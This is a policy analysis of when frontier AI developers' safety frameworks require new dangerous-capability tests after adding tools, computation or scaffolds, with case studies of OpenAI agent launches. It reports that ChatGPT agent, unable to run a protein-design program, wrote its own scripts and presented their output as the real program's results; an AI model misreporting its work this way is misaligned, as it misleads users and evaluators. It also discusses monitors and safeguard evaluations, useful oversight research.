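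The Code of Practice's examples of triggers for a new assessment include a material change in a model's capabilities, propensities or affordances, such as through further post-training, access to additional tools or more computation at the time of use. OpenAI's version mentions post-training but omits tools and computation. Because that document is a public summary of a longer framework that OpenAI maintains under the Code, the omission doesn't free the company from anything it has signed. But someone who read only the summary could reasonably conclude that giving a model a new tool, such as a terminal, matters less than training it further.

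The timing also differs. Under the Code, if a developer's own deliberate change to a model makes an update necessary, the developer must finish the assessment and the update before putting the change on the market. In its summary, OpenAI says only that it will update the report after an assessment, not whether either will happen before launch. The order matters for a new tool because an assessment finished after launch can't prevent it.

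OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. The exception for unchanged capabilities depends on what "capability" means, which is disputed. Someone who thinks it refers to the weights could add a browser and conclude that no update is needed. The exception for an imminent successor avoids duplicated work, but the older model may stay on sale afterwards with its new tools attached.

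Apart from these updates, OpenAI may, but does not have to, run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a new report when they deploy a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model, but leaves them to explain how they decide what qualifies. OpenAI's framework under that law doesn't define the phrase, and its rules for updating reports apply only to models covered by the EU AI Act.

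### Anthropic's schedule and what replaced it

Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a comprehensive assessment after fourfold growth in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training enhancements. Effective compute is the amount of computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, so doubling both increases it fourfold.

Adding a tool doesn't change effective compute because it involves no training. A tool could count only as one of the accumulated enhancements, which Anthropic measured in months. Suppose the company completed an assessment in January and launched a browser in April. The browser wouldn't trigger an assessment in April, but the six months would run out in July, and Anthropic would then have to assess the model as it stood. This rule didn't require anyone to decide whether the browser was important, but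 it would also have allowed testing of a much more dangerous tool launched in February to be delayed until July.

The original 2023 policy set the interval at three months. Anthropic found that this pushed teams to repeat evaluations instead of improving their methods or testing more thoroughly. According to Anthropic (2026), one set of evaluations finished three days late because the teams were refining their elicitation, and the company thought the delay had produced better results. It doubled the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed work. This meant that when a model gained new tools, its most recent tests might be older but better. That may have been the right choice, since a weak test provides little information about a new tool, even if the test is recent.

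Version 3 of Anthropic's policy replaced the schedule in February 2026. Under the current version, 3.4, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its publicly released models and certain internal ones. Each report must include evaluations of the models' capabilities and behaviour, the protections in place, and an overall judgement of risk. The policy doesn't explicitly require every evaluation to be new, so a report could meet the deadline while relying partly on tests run before a tool existed.

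Between Risk Reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it determines to be significantly more capable than the models it has already analysed. Under version 3.1, Anthropic compared the new model with those in its most recent Risk Report. Within months, it widened the comparison to every model for which it has publicly analysed risks from chemical or biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment or automated research, including in a system card. This change can only make it harder for a new model to count as significantly more capable.

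This rule is a poor fit for an agent product with unchanged weights. Anthropic has to check whether a newly released model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, but such a product uses a model that Anthropic has already analysed. The rule would apply only if Anthropic treated the model and its new tools together as a new model, which the policy doesn't require.

The next Risk Report should therefore be the first to deal with the tool, and it could come out almost seven months after the tool's launch. A report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic published one on 31 January that covered its models as of 1 January, a browser launched on 2 January would fall outside it. The next report could come out as late as 31 July.

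Two other parts of Anthropic's policy come closer to covering the effect of tools because they depend on how the company uses a model. Any internal model that Anthropic deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research must appear in a Risk Report. In version 3.1, Anthropic also set a threshold for systems that people rely on heavily, that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", and that have a moderate ability to act on their own and conceal their actions. A model could cross that threshold by gaining more access, even if its skills stayed the same.

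Google DeepMind also began with fixed intervals. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, in 2024, it aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The 2026 version puts more weight on the alert thresholds described earlier, which, unlike fixed intervals, tie the timing of a new assessment to how much margin remains. But a threshold set without a particular tool in mind may leave too little margin for the capability that tool adds.

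### Applying the rules to four launches

Suppose OpenAI gives a model its first browser without changing the weights, and the model is somewhat below the High threshold in biology. The browser would almost certainly count as a significant new feature under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It is less clear whether the existing Capabilities Report still applies. If the testers used a browser at least as good as the new one, the report still describes the product. If they tested biology without any web access and the model scored close to the warning level, the report is out of date and OpenAI should test again.

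No document in the table automatically requires new dangerous-capability tests when a model is first given a browser. The Code of Practice names additional tools as a possible trigger, but the company would still have to decide whether the change was material and whether it undermined the case for accepting the risks. Under version 2 of Anthropic's policy, the browser would have counted towards the next six-month assessment, while under version 3.4 it would not be addressed until the next Risk Report.

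If a model is already rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI would have a Safeguards Report for the risks at that level, so reaching High again wouldn't be a reason for an assessment. Adding a terminal could still be a reason if it gave the model a plausible chance of reaching Critical, which OpenAI defines partly by what a "tool-augmented model" can do. It could also be a reason if it made the Safeguards Report inapplicable, for example because the report relied on the model having no way to run commands.

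The Safeguards Report is the one more likely to be out of date, and a capability test is a poor way to update it. In its list of changes to the 2025 framework, OpenAI called rerunning capability evaluations on a model with its safeguards in place a "flawed approach" and said it would assess each safeguard instead. One method it suggests is a "canary evaluation", which checks whether the model can get past a simpler, weaker version of a security control. If it can't, it is less likely to get past the real one. OpenAI would learn more about a new terminal from this than from more hacking puzzles. Anthropic's rule for updates between Risk Reports doesn't list cybersecurity among its risks, so a terminal that mattered only for hacking would be unlikely to trigger an update.

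In the third case, a company runs thousands of copies of a model in parallel and lets them divide up a problem, without giving them any tool that a single copy didn't have. Several of the documents give strong grounds for a new assessment here, though a check for added tools alone would find no change. If the copies together can solve problems that no single copy can, that may well be a substantial increase in the capability frontier, and OpenAI's wording covers it even if only employees use the system. OpenAI's High threshold in cybersecurity is also partly about removing limits on the scale of attacks, and running more copies would remove such limits.

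The Code of Practice treats both added tools and more computation at the time of use as possible grounds for an update. Anthropic's policy would require the company to include the model in its next Risk Report if it used agents running on the model for its own large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic sold the same arrangement to customers, the report would cover the model only because it was already public. The policy has no separate rule for running more copies at once.

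The last case is a connector, which lets a user link the model to an outside service such as an email account or a company's files. If the product already has dozens of connectors, one more is unlikely to be a significant new feature in OpenAI's sense. But it can matter more than a browser if it gives the model access to a bank account or a factory's controls. OpenAI's legal framework covers integrations that materially increase risk, but its example specifies integrations "into OpenAI's systems". A connector to a customer's factory fits that phrase only loosely, though the example isn't meant to be exhaustive.

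Users often add connectors themselves, so a model's affordances can change without the company launching anything. Rules triggered by deployment can still work if the company assesses the ability to connect services once, at the outset, assuming the most dangerous service it allows. It would then reassess only before allowing a more dangerous one. Anthropic's threshold for systems with extensive access to sensitive assets fits this case better than any of the capability rules, because it depends on what the system can reach. But it concerns sabotage that would raise the odds of a later global catastrophe, so it wouldn't cover access to an ordinary inbox.

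### How much should companies be free to decide?

The outcome in all four cases depends on words such as "significant", "material" and "reasonably", which the company interprets first. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the 2025 text clearly better than the previous version but "underspecified". According to the critique, OpenAI hadn't said how confident it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework didn't commit it to much. The same objection applies to the triggers, because OpenAI sets no standard for deciding when a report is no longer reasonably applicable.

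In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined what the framework requires of OpenAI and what it only encourages or permits. They found, among other things, that it encourages the company to deploy systems with dangerous capabilities and allows the chief executive to deploy even more dangerous ones. The framework's text supports their point about final authority, since OpenAI's leadership decides whether to deploy and may accept any remaining risk. But the board can overrule the leadership, and a policy can lead people to run tests even if it doesn't guarantee them.

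Version 3 of Anthropic's policy has drawn similar criticism. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi calls flexibility the policy's fundamental design principle and says he would normally pay closer attention to the exact wording of such a document. He still expects the policy to have some influence on the company's actions. The same seems true of the phrase "significantly more capable". Employees can use it to know what to watch for, but it would be hard to prove that Anthropic had broken it.

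The companies have a reasonable case for keeping some discretion. Anthropic tried precise rules and found that they sometimes got in the way of good testing. Besides the evaluations that ran three days late, Anthropic described replacing the placeholder tasks in its autonomy evaluation with ones it considered stronger evidence, then finding that the old policy might have required a formal amendment first. It concluded that it needed more flexibility and a better way to track its own compliance. A precise list of tools would also go out of date. A rule written in 2025 to cover browsers and terminals would require new testing for a trivial browser but not for thousands of agents working in parallel.

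Part of OpenAI's argument is that it now releases models more often and expects most deployments to need few new safeguards because they can reuse existing ones. If every connector triggered a full assessment, evaluators would spend their time on harmless products and have less for dangerous ones.

These are good arguments against a rigid list of tools, but they don't justify letting a company decide both what counts as a significant change and when to look for one. Outsiders could in principle have noticed that Anthropic's tests were three days late, because the policy gave a date, but they have no comparable way to check whether a model is "significantly more capable". Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the review covers procedure, not substance. Reviewers can check whether a Risk Report came out within six months, but the review isn't designed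 to determine whether a new agent product deserved its own analysis in between.

A Risk Report requires a full outside review only if it covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits important information. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, calls the first condition a very high bar. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also ask for a review. Neither provision is likely to trigger a review when the company wrongly dismisses a modest tool launch.

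A deadline for reassessing a model limits the damage if a developer misjudges the effect of a new tool. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy keeps such a deadline, so if Anthropic misjudges the effect of adding a browser in January, it still has to reassess the model by the summer. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no equivalent, although the six-month decision in OpenAI's legal framework partly makes up for this for its most capable models in Europe.

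Companies could also keep a record of the launches they decide not to assess. OpenAI already documents the relevant reports that reach its Safety Advisory Group, along with the group's decisions and reasoning, but a launch that nobody refers to the group may leave no record. The product team could write a few sentences naming the old report and explaining why it still applies. A later reviewer could then check that explanation, and writing it would take far less time than running the tests.

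## How developers have answered in practice

Between January 2025 and March 2026, OpenAI released products that gave its models new tools, more computation or both. It ran a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations for some. For others, it repeated only the tests it thought the change could affect, or referred readers to an earlier model's system card. Anthropic had reassessed its updated model when it introduced computer use in October 2024.

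The table lists nine OpenAI launches, rated under two versions of the company's Preparedness Framework. Under the first version, which it replaced in April 2025, OpenAI rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It could deploy a model only if the rating was Medium or lower once safeguards were in place. The second version covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and keeps only the High and Critical levels.

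| Launch | Dangerous-capability tests that OpenAI reported | Rating | Further training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | Two tests adapted to computer use; other ratings carried over from GPT-4o | Medium in persuasion, Low elsewhere | Yes |
| Deep research, February 2025 | Full set, with and without browsing | Medium in all four categories | Yes |
| o3 Operator, May 2025 | A comparison with o3 in biology; ratings carried over from o3 | Below High | Yes, described as minimal |
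| o3-pro, June 2025 | None of its own; refers to o3's system card | Below High, for o3 | None reported |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Full set | High in biology and chemistry, as a precaution | Yes |
| GPT-5 Thinking Pro, August 2025 | Biology only | High in biology and chemistry, for the underlying model | No |
| GPT-5-Codex, September 2025 | Cybersecurity; biology rating carried over from GPT-5 | High in biology and chemistry, below High in cybersecurity | Yes |
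| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | New assessment | High in cybersecurity, as a precaution | New model |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | None published | None published | Probably not |

None of these launches added tools to a model with unchanged weights. OpenAI trained all the agent products further, and the Pro versions, which seem to keep their weights, added computation rather than tools. OpenAI therefore didn't have to decide in these cases whether tools alone justified new tests, but its reasons for testing or not testing still show what it thought tools could change.

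### Deep research and the problem of looking up answers

OpenAI's deep research answers a question by searching the web in many steps and writing a report with citations. According to the *Deep Research System Card* (2025), it runs on an early version of o3 that OpenAI trained to search, click, scroll and combine information from many websites. It can also run Python code, but that code has no internet access.

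OpenAI tested the released deep research model and a research version that lacked the final safety training. It tested them with and without browsing and adjusted the scaffold for each kind of test. Deep research rated Medium in all four categories and was the first OpenAI model to reach Medium in cybersecurity. In biology, the rating reflected its ability to help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. Several of the biology tests also suggested that OpenAI's models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, an ability that would have meant a High rating.

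The persuasion rating took account of the product as well as the model. OpenAI found that deep research wrote impressive arguments, but it was slow, used a lot of computation and had low usage limits, so anyone running a mass propaganda campaign would probably choose something cheaper. That argument was reasonable for the product as of February 2025, but it would need to be reconsidered if OpenAI made the product faster or raised the limits.

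As with Humanity's Last Exam, a browser let the model look up answers to cybersecurity tests. Many of these tests are puzzles from public competitions, and people post the solutions online. To solve one, the model has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. Some cheating is easy to spot, but a model may also come across part of a solution, or the puzzle's source code, while looking for something else. OpenAI doesn't count it as cheating if the model finds the solution to a different puzzle.

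In its cybersecurity testing, OpenAI calculated a deliberately generous score that included attempts where the model may have looked up the answer. Even that score was below the High threshold. This approach works well when the score is low, because including possible cheating can only make the model look more dangerous. If the score had been above the threshold, OpenAI would have had to work out which successes were real.

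OpenAI published the system card for deep research on 25 February, after Pro subscribers already had access to the product. The company says it ran its safety tests and dangerous-capability evaluations before that first launch, then did more human and automated testing for "select risks" before offering the product more widely. The card's late publication therefore doesn't show that the tests were late. But the first subscribers used the product before outsiders could see that OpenAI had given it its highest cybersecurity risk rating yet.

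### What new tests found for ChatGPT agent

OpenAI ran new evaluations of ChatGPT agent, which built on deep research, in all three categories of the revised framework and compared the results with those of earlier models. For several of the biology tests, the company used a version trained not to refuse dangerous requests. The table shows the main comparisons and whether the agent had its browser.

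| Test | Browser available? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions on making a biological threat | Yes | The agent and o3 with browsing both scored above 20% on each of five stages |
| 350 questions on virology experiments that went wrong | Yes | No better than earlier models, though all beat the average human score of 40% |
| 108 questions on faulty laboratory protocols | Yes | The best of the models, but below the median expert's 42% |
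| Ten hard biology questions that depend on literature searches | Yes | Four correct, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3 |
| More than 100 security puzzles | No, in the published comparison | About the same as o3 and o4-mini, a smaller model |
| Reproducing AI research papers | With and without | About the same as o3, with no gain from browsing |

SecureBio, the outside biosecurity group, ran the ten-question test. It chose questions that o3 usually got wrong and that required finding a particular publication or combining several, so the test favoured a product built for research. With only ten questions, luck could also affect the score. If o3 had a 15% chance of answering each one correctly, it would get four or more right about one time in 20. On a separate virology test, the agent and o3 both answered SecureBio's ten easier questions correctly and failed the 15 hard ones.

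The agent was less impressive at operating specialist software. In one SecureBio task, it couldn't install or run a program for designing proteins, so it wrote its own replacement scripts and presented their output as the real program's results. However, it got a perfect score in almost every attempt at a simpler task, writing code to design DNA fragments. Seven other experts, who each spent three to five hours with the agent, also rated its knowledge more highly than its ability to carry out tasks with tools. They thought it could save graduate students days of research, but that an undergraduate would still need laboratory skills and judgement. Some of its mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

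SecureBio tested the agent through ChatGPT, so it examined something close to what customers would get. But during two of the tests, the agent apparently began answering after about 15 seconds of thought instead of running long chains of searches and code. Its scores fell below o3's. A tester in that position can't tell whether a low score reflects the model, a bug or a temporary setting. Testing the finished product is more informative than testing the model only if the product stays the same during the test.

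OpenAI had earlier reported that o3 with browsing scored 43% on the test of faulty laboratory protocols, slightly above the median expert's 42%. After OpenAI did more to exclude looked-up answers, which it treated as cheating, o3's score fell below the expert's. A few questions could therefore decide whether a model with a browser seemed better than a typical specialist.

The agent's precautionary High rating in biology reflected a small improvement over models that had already been close to the threshold. OpenAI explained that recent improvements might each look minor but could together take a model over the threshold. This is a good reason to compare a new product with the threshold as well as with its predecessor, because comparing it only with its predecessor can miss the cumulative change.

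Because of the rating, OpenAI set up a two-stage monitor for all of the agent's traffic, including users' messages, calls to outside tools, and the agent's final answers. A fast classifier picks out anything related to biology, and a slower reasoning model determines whether the response is safe to show.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI focused on results from tests without browsing, so that the agent couldn't look up solutions. It counted a puzzle as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded. OpenAI had made the puzzle set much harder since o3's release, so it reran o3 on the new set for a fair comparison. It also tested the agent on two simulated networks, where the agent had to plan and carry out a series of attacks. Neither the agent nor the earlier models completed either network without partial solution code.

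These results are good evidence that the new training hadn't made the model much better at hacking, but weaker evidence about the product, because the published comparison left out the product's most important new tool, the browser. For deep research, OpenAI had reported that the model stayed below the High threshold even with browsing on and every suspicious success counted. A similar figure for ChatGPT agent would have shown more clearly how much the browser could help an attacker.

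### Operator and the limits of partial testing

OpenAI had taken a narrower approach with Operator, its first product for controlling a browser with a mouse and keyboard. The *Operator System Card* (2025) carried over the Medium rating for persuasion and Low rating for cybersecurity from GPT-4o, the model Operator was based on. OpenAI argued that the new capability was visual browsing, which could plausibly affect only two of its evaluations. One tests whether an agent can help automate biological laboratory or design work, and the other whether it can acquire resources and run copies of AI models by itself.

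OpenAI adapted both evaluations to how Operator works. On the biological tasks, Operator succeeded 1% of the time, often failing because it misread long strings of DNA letters on the screen. In one task, it found the right page in all ten attempts but never copied the sequence correctly.

The 1% figure is hard to reconcile with the examples OpenAI published. Operator completed one of the three "representative" tasks in all ten attempts, another in two and the third in none, an average of 40%. If those three were part of the full set, the set would need around a hundred tasks or more, with Operator failing almost all of them, to bring the average down to 1%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks. The task Operator completed every time only involved reaching a page on a DNA supplier's website and reading a sentence from it, so it doesn't show that Operator could have placed a useful order.

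In the autonomy evaluation, OpenAI ran each task ten times and allowed up to 400 steps. It also tried more detailed prompts that worked around Operator's known weaknesses. The table shows some of the results.

| Task | Operator | Operator with detailed prompts | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a Bitcoin wallet | 10% | 30% | 86% |
| Find an access key in the computer's files | 0% | 0% | 32% |
| Set up a relay to OpenAI's models, given the key | 20% | 80% | 18% |
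| Load packaged software and start a server | 0% | 90% | No result |
| Register with a cloud provider and start a machine | 60% | 80% | No result |

Operator did much worse than GPT-4o at creating a wallet and finding a key. It worked from screenshots and almost always tried to read and retype long keys instead of copying and pasting them. It also made mistakes when editing code in ordinary text editors. Giving a model a new way to act can lower its score if the test forces it to do everything that way.

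OpenAI rated Operator Low in autonomy because it thought a model would need to do well on all the main tasks to act by itself in the real world. Operator was good at renting a machine but failed the other main tasks. That requirement makes sense for a plan that needs every step, but the failures had a common cause that OpenAI could remove by adding a terminal. Some of the scores were also sensitive to how detailed the prompts were. An increase from 0% to 90% isn't chance, even with only ten runs per task, though a difference of 10 or 20 points might be.

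The argument for carrying over the other ratings was reasonable for the browser. Clicking through web pages would probably help the model little in a cybersecurity test where it already had a terminal. However, OpenAI had also used reinforcement learning to improve Operator's reasoning, error correction and ability to adapt to unexpected events. Those skills could matter for hacking or persuasion even without a browser. OpenAI addressed the new tool but not the effect of this training on the ratings it carried over.

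In May 2025, OpenAI replaced the model behind Operator with a version of o3. In the addendum describing the change, OpenAI (2025) carried over o3's ratings, which were below High in all three categories. Its reasons were that the model had minimal extra training and no direct access to a terminal or coding environment. OpenAI also confirmed that the new version did worse than o3 on its biology evaluations.

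That biology check was a useful addition because the extra training might have had unintended effects. But OpenAI published no scores and didn't say whether the version it compared with o3 had its safety training. If it did, some of the lower scores might reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability. The reason about the terminal also stopped applying less than two months later, when ChatGPT agent got one along with new training. OpenAI tested that product in full.

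### Coding agents from GPT-5-Codex onwards

Coding agents already had a terminal, so OpenAI's later launches mostly involved better training and longer runs with familiar tools. GPT-5-Codex is a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI trained on real programming tasks in a variety of environments. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025), the extra training data emphasised a human-like coding style. OpenAI treated GPT-5-Codex as High in biology, like GPT-5, and turned on the same safeguards, but reported no new biology tests.

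OpenAI did test cybersecurity again. GPT-5-Codex performed significantly better than its predecessors on security puzzles and simulated networks, though OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judged it still below the High capability threshold. OpenAI doesn't give the scores or say how far below the threshold the model was. The result suggests that it is risky to predict the effects of training from its purpose, since a company that assumed a more natural coding style was irrelevant to hacking would have missed the improvement.

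The addendum has no separate result for AI self-improvement, the category where a better programming agent seems most likely to matter. It refers to the original GPT-5 assessment for the model's capabilities in general. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI ran self-improvement tests on GPT-5-Codex without publishing them or decided that the earlier results were enough.

OpenAI also assessed three later coding models under its framework. OpenAI says GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was its first model trained to work across several context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once). The model does this through compaction, the same method of summarising earlier work that made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3, and can work through millions of tokens in one task. Compaction is usually part of the scaffold, but here it was part of the model's training. OpenAI described the model as very capable in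 cybersecurity but below High, and expected capabilities to keep increasing rapidly.

Its successor, GPT-5.2-Codex, was better at long tasks and significantly stronger in cybersecurity, but OpenAI again placed it below High. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex, launched in February 2026, had reached the High threshold in cybersecurity, but it could no longer rule this out. It therefore treated a launch as High in cybersecurity for the first time and turned on the safeguards for that level. It reported that the model was below High in AI self-improvement.

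This sequence resembles the one in biology, where OpenAI moved from "on the cusp" to a precautionary High rating in less than five months. In both fields, successive agent products came gradually closer to a threshold until OpenAI no longer trusted its tests to show that the latest one was below it. Testing each new model revealed that they were getting closer. But because OpenAI changed the training each time, the coding agents don't show whether it would have tested as often if it had only improved the scaffold.

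### More computation with the same model

o3-pro is a useful comparison because it left the model alone. It is a version of o3 that thinks for longer, and it can use similar tools, including web search and Python. In OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company reported that o3-pro consistently did better than o3 on academic tests, and that expert reviewers preferred its answers in every category tested. For safety, it referred readers to o3's system card, on the grounds that "o3-pro uses the same underlying model as o3". In that card, OpenAI had rated o3 below High in all three categories.

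A developer can't show that old results still apply just by pointing out that the model is the same, because AISI has found that extra computation alone produces large gains in cybersecurity. The argument is stronger if the old tests already allowed for that computation, as some of OpenAI's do. When OpenAI later ran o3 on its revised security puzzles, it gave the model 12 attempts at each and counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeded. This is more generous than scoring a product that makes several attempts, because the product has to choose the best one itself. A biology test that scores a single written answer doesn't allow for extra computation in the same way.

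Critics objected to the lack of separate results. Their comments appear under *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), a LessWrong forum post about later Pro models ("SOTA" means "state of the art"). Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argued that a system card should cover the whole system because the model isn't all that matters. If OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because it expected similar results and had better uses for the time, he wrote, "they should just say that". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wanted o3-pro's scores on the same charts as other models' scores, since the results were presumably different.

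OpenAI was more specific about GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-5 Thinking Pro runs the ordinary thinking model with several lines of reasoning in parallel. In passages of the GPT-5 system card quoted in the comments on *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, OpenAI explained that it hadn't repeated its general safety evaluations because the results for the ordinary model were "strong proxies". It did rerun the biology evaluations, because parallel computation could improve the scores and the ordinary model was near the High threshold.

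OpenAI applied the safety margin argument by using the distance to a threshold to decide which tests to repeat, and it explained the decision publicly. It could use the same approach for a browser or a terminal. OpenAI had already decided to treat the ordinary thinking model as High in biology, as it had ChatGPT agent, so the need for those safeguards no longer depended on the new tests. The tests could still show how much the extra computation added and whether the Pro version was approaching Critical.

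Parv Mahajan and a colleague raised concerns about GPT-5.4 Pro in a LessWrong post. OpenAI released the model on 5 March 2026 together with GPT-5.4 Thinking, but the system card covered only the Thinking version. The two judged from OpenAI's published benchmark scores that the Pro version was probably the best system in the world for many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, including some in biology and cybersecurity. They had noticed the problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, after spending $6,000 to run it on LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks, by accident instead of the cheaper Thinking version.

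GPT-5.2 Pro did much better than the researchers expected. On questions about scientific figures, it scored 78.3% without tools, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6 with tools. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, eight weeks before Anthropic released Opus 4.6. The researchers estimated that for at least those two months, the leading system for biology tasks with both helpful and harmful uses had no published safety evaluation. One benchmark is weak evidence for such a broad claim, but the result shows that extra computation can raise a score as much as tools can.

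Mahajan and his colleague later corrected part of the post after readers pointed out that the Pro versions were probably scaffolding around the Thinking models, and that others had already made the same complaint about o3-pro. One commenter suggested that OpenAI considers any scaffold safe if the underlying model is safe to release, since the tests of that model should account for even a malicious scaffold. The commenter added that OpenAI had never said this explicitly about the later Pro models, though some of its documentation implied it. The two replied that OpenAI's reason for testing GPT-5 Thinking Pro in biology might apply to later versions too.

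They have a good case for asking OpenAI to publish test results for GPT-5.4 Pro or explain why the old ones were enough. They have much weaker grounds for believing that the company ran no comparable tests, because they are relying on the absence of public information, and they acknowledged that OpenAI might have tested the system internally. They also thought it highly unlikely that the system posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's existing safeguards, such as its classifiers for dangerous requests, would cover it. On that view, the missing results mattered mainly because, without them, researchers and policymakers couldn't see how quickly dangerous capabilities were improving.

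### When the tested model isn't the released one

A company that relies on an earlier system card also has to know which version of the model the card describes. In December 2024, Zvi complained in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that OpenAI had tested a different version of its o1 reasoning model from the one it released. He had noticed that o1 often did worse in the system card than o1-preview, the version it replaced. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, wrote at the time that OpenAI hadn't run some of the benchmarks on the release version.

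Zvi asked OpenAI which results described the full o1 and its Pro version, and sent the company a draft of his post. He had received no substantive reply when he published two days later, but that is a short deadline for a technical question, so the silence is weak evidence about OpenAI's testing. His complaint still matters for later products. If the scores in a system card come from a weaker, earlier version, the safety margin is smaller than it appears, and a company that applies those scores to the model with a new browser is starting from an inaccurate baseline.

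OpenAI acknowledged a milder version of this problem with deep research, warning that the released model's exact scores might differ from those in the system card because of its final settings and instructions. These small differences are hard to avoid because a company has to finish testing before the product is final.

### Features that arrive without a system card

OpenAI also adds features too small to get a system card. In January 2025, it let ChatGPT users schedule tasks for GPT-4o to carry out later. This gave the model a new affordance, since it could start work when the user wasn't there. The entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* doesn't mention a safety assessment, but neither do most entries for minor features. Staff may have considered the risks and found nothing worth publishing. GPT-4o was rated Low in cybersecurity and autonomy at the time, so scheduling seems unlikely to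 have brought it close to High.

A change in access can matter more than a new feature. OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex on 15 September 2025 for use in its own Codex products. Eight days later, it made the same model available through its API, where programmers can connect it to their own tools. According to the addendum, OpenAI had designed GPT-5-Codex to support "versatile tool use", and the earlier cybersecurity assessment could cover this wider access if the testers had used tools as good as the ones programmers can connect.

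By default, Codex runs GPT-5-Codex's commands in a sandbox that blocks network access and prevents changes to files outside the user's project. A programmer who builds a separate product around the model has to provide equivalent restrictions or do without them. So although OpenAI could keep its finding that GPT-5-Codex was below High in cybersecurity, it couldn't count on the Codex sandbox to contain the model's mistakes in other companies' software.

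## Smaller tests that could replace a full assessment

A developer that adds a browser to a tested model has options between repeating every dangerous-capability evaluation and doing nothing. The table compares five, which a developer can combine. The effort estimates are rough guesses, except for the 20 business days, which comes from the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. This part of the EU Code of Practice covers the most advanced models and treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most full evaluations.

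| Option | What it can detect | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written justification for relying on earlier results | Tools, permissions or running times that the earlier tests left out | Gains that nobody expected | Hours or days of staff time |
| Re-run of the evaluations the tool could affect | Gains in the fields the developer picked | Gains in other fields | Days of staff time, plus computing |
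| Automated test at set trigger points | Large jumps in score, soon after they happen | Small gains, and skills that automated tasks can't measure | Little per run, but a lot to build |
| Full testing at fixed intervals | Surprises and accumulated gains | Changes between two rounds, until the next one | At least 20 business days per round |
| Monitoring after release | Actual misuse, and uses nobody had thought of | Misuse that looks harmless or happens out of sight | Staff and computing for as long as the product is on sale |

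METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers that METR doesn't necessarily endorse, shows what a written justification could contain. The developer compares the new model with a "safe reference model", usually one that has been through a full assessment. It must find that the new model has no materially different way to cause severe harm, scores at most negligibly higher on lightweight benchmarks, and has no other known difference that would materially raise the risk. It then records its reasons and evidence, including a few benchmark results.

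The template follows the Code, which treats the same model with different tools as separate versions. A developer can therefore compare a model with a browser to the same model without one. Adding a laboratory robot would probably fail the comparison's first condition, whatever the benchmarks showed, because it creates a new way to cause harm.

To re-run only some evaluations, a developer has to predict which ones the tool could affect, as OpenAI did when it adapted two for Operator. The developer can check this prediction with little extra work by adding a few tests from fields where it expects no change. If those scores change, the prediction was wrong and the developer should test more widely.

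Monitoring doesn't depend on such predictions. The European Commission's suggested methods include user feedback, rewards for reporting faults, and watching public forums and known malware. Developers also give some outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. But all this happens after release. An attempted hack leaves traces in the model's tool calls, but someone who reads an answer and then works in a laboratory may leave none. Monitoring is therefore a poor substitute for testing a model close to a threshold, though it is useful alongside a test.

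### Lighter tests in the Code and at OpenAI

Developers that sign the Code agree to run "lighter-touch model evaluations" throughout a model's life, at trigger points that they describe and justify in their own frameworks. Trigger points can be based on time, training compute, user access, computation at the time of use or affordances, so adding a tool can trigger an evaluation. These lighter tests needn't meet the standards for a full assessment, which include state-of-the-art elicitation and, in most cases, independent outside evaluators. A set of automated tests that runs overnight would be enough. If the results are concerning, the developer widens the assessment or starts a full one, but it can keep any earlier parts that are still appropriate.

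A low score on a lighter test is weak evidence that a model is safe, because testers put less effort into eliciting its capabilities. Such a test is better at detecting whether a new tool has made the model more capable, since a tool that helps a lot may raise the score even in a mediocre scaffold. It can still miss the change if the model fails every task both with and without the tool.

METR's template explicitly calls for the company to run lighter tests during development before it gives the model new tools. It also calls for these tests after each doubling of effective compute and each phase of post-training.

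OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is much looser, saying only that the company "may from time to time" run lighter tests. OpenAI could run none without contradicting that passage, although the Code would still apply to OpenAI. One of the framework's two example triggers is a reason to believe that the risk has changed, which is partly circular because the point of a lighter test is to find that out. Changing "may" to "will" and naming new kinds of tool as a trigger would probably take OpenAI little extra effort, since it already has automated tests.

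### From an automated score to a deeper study

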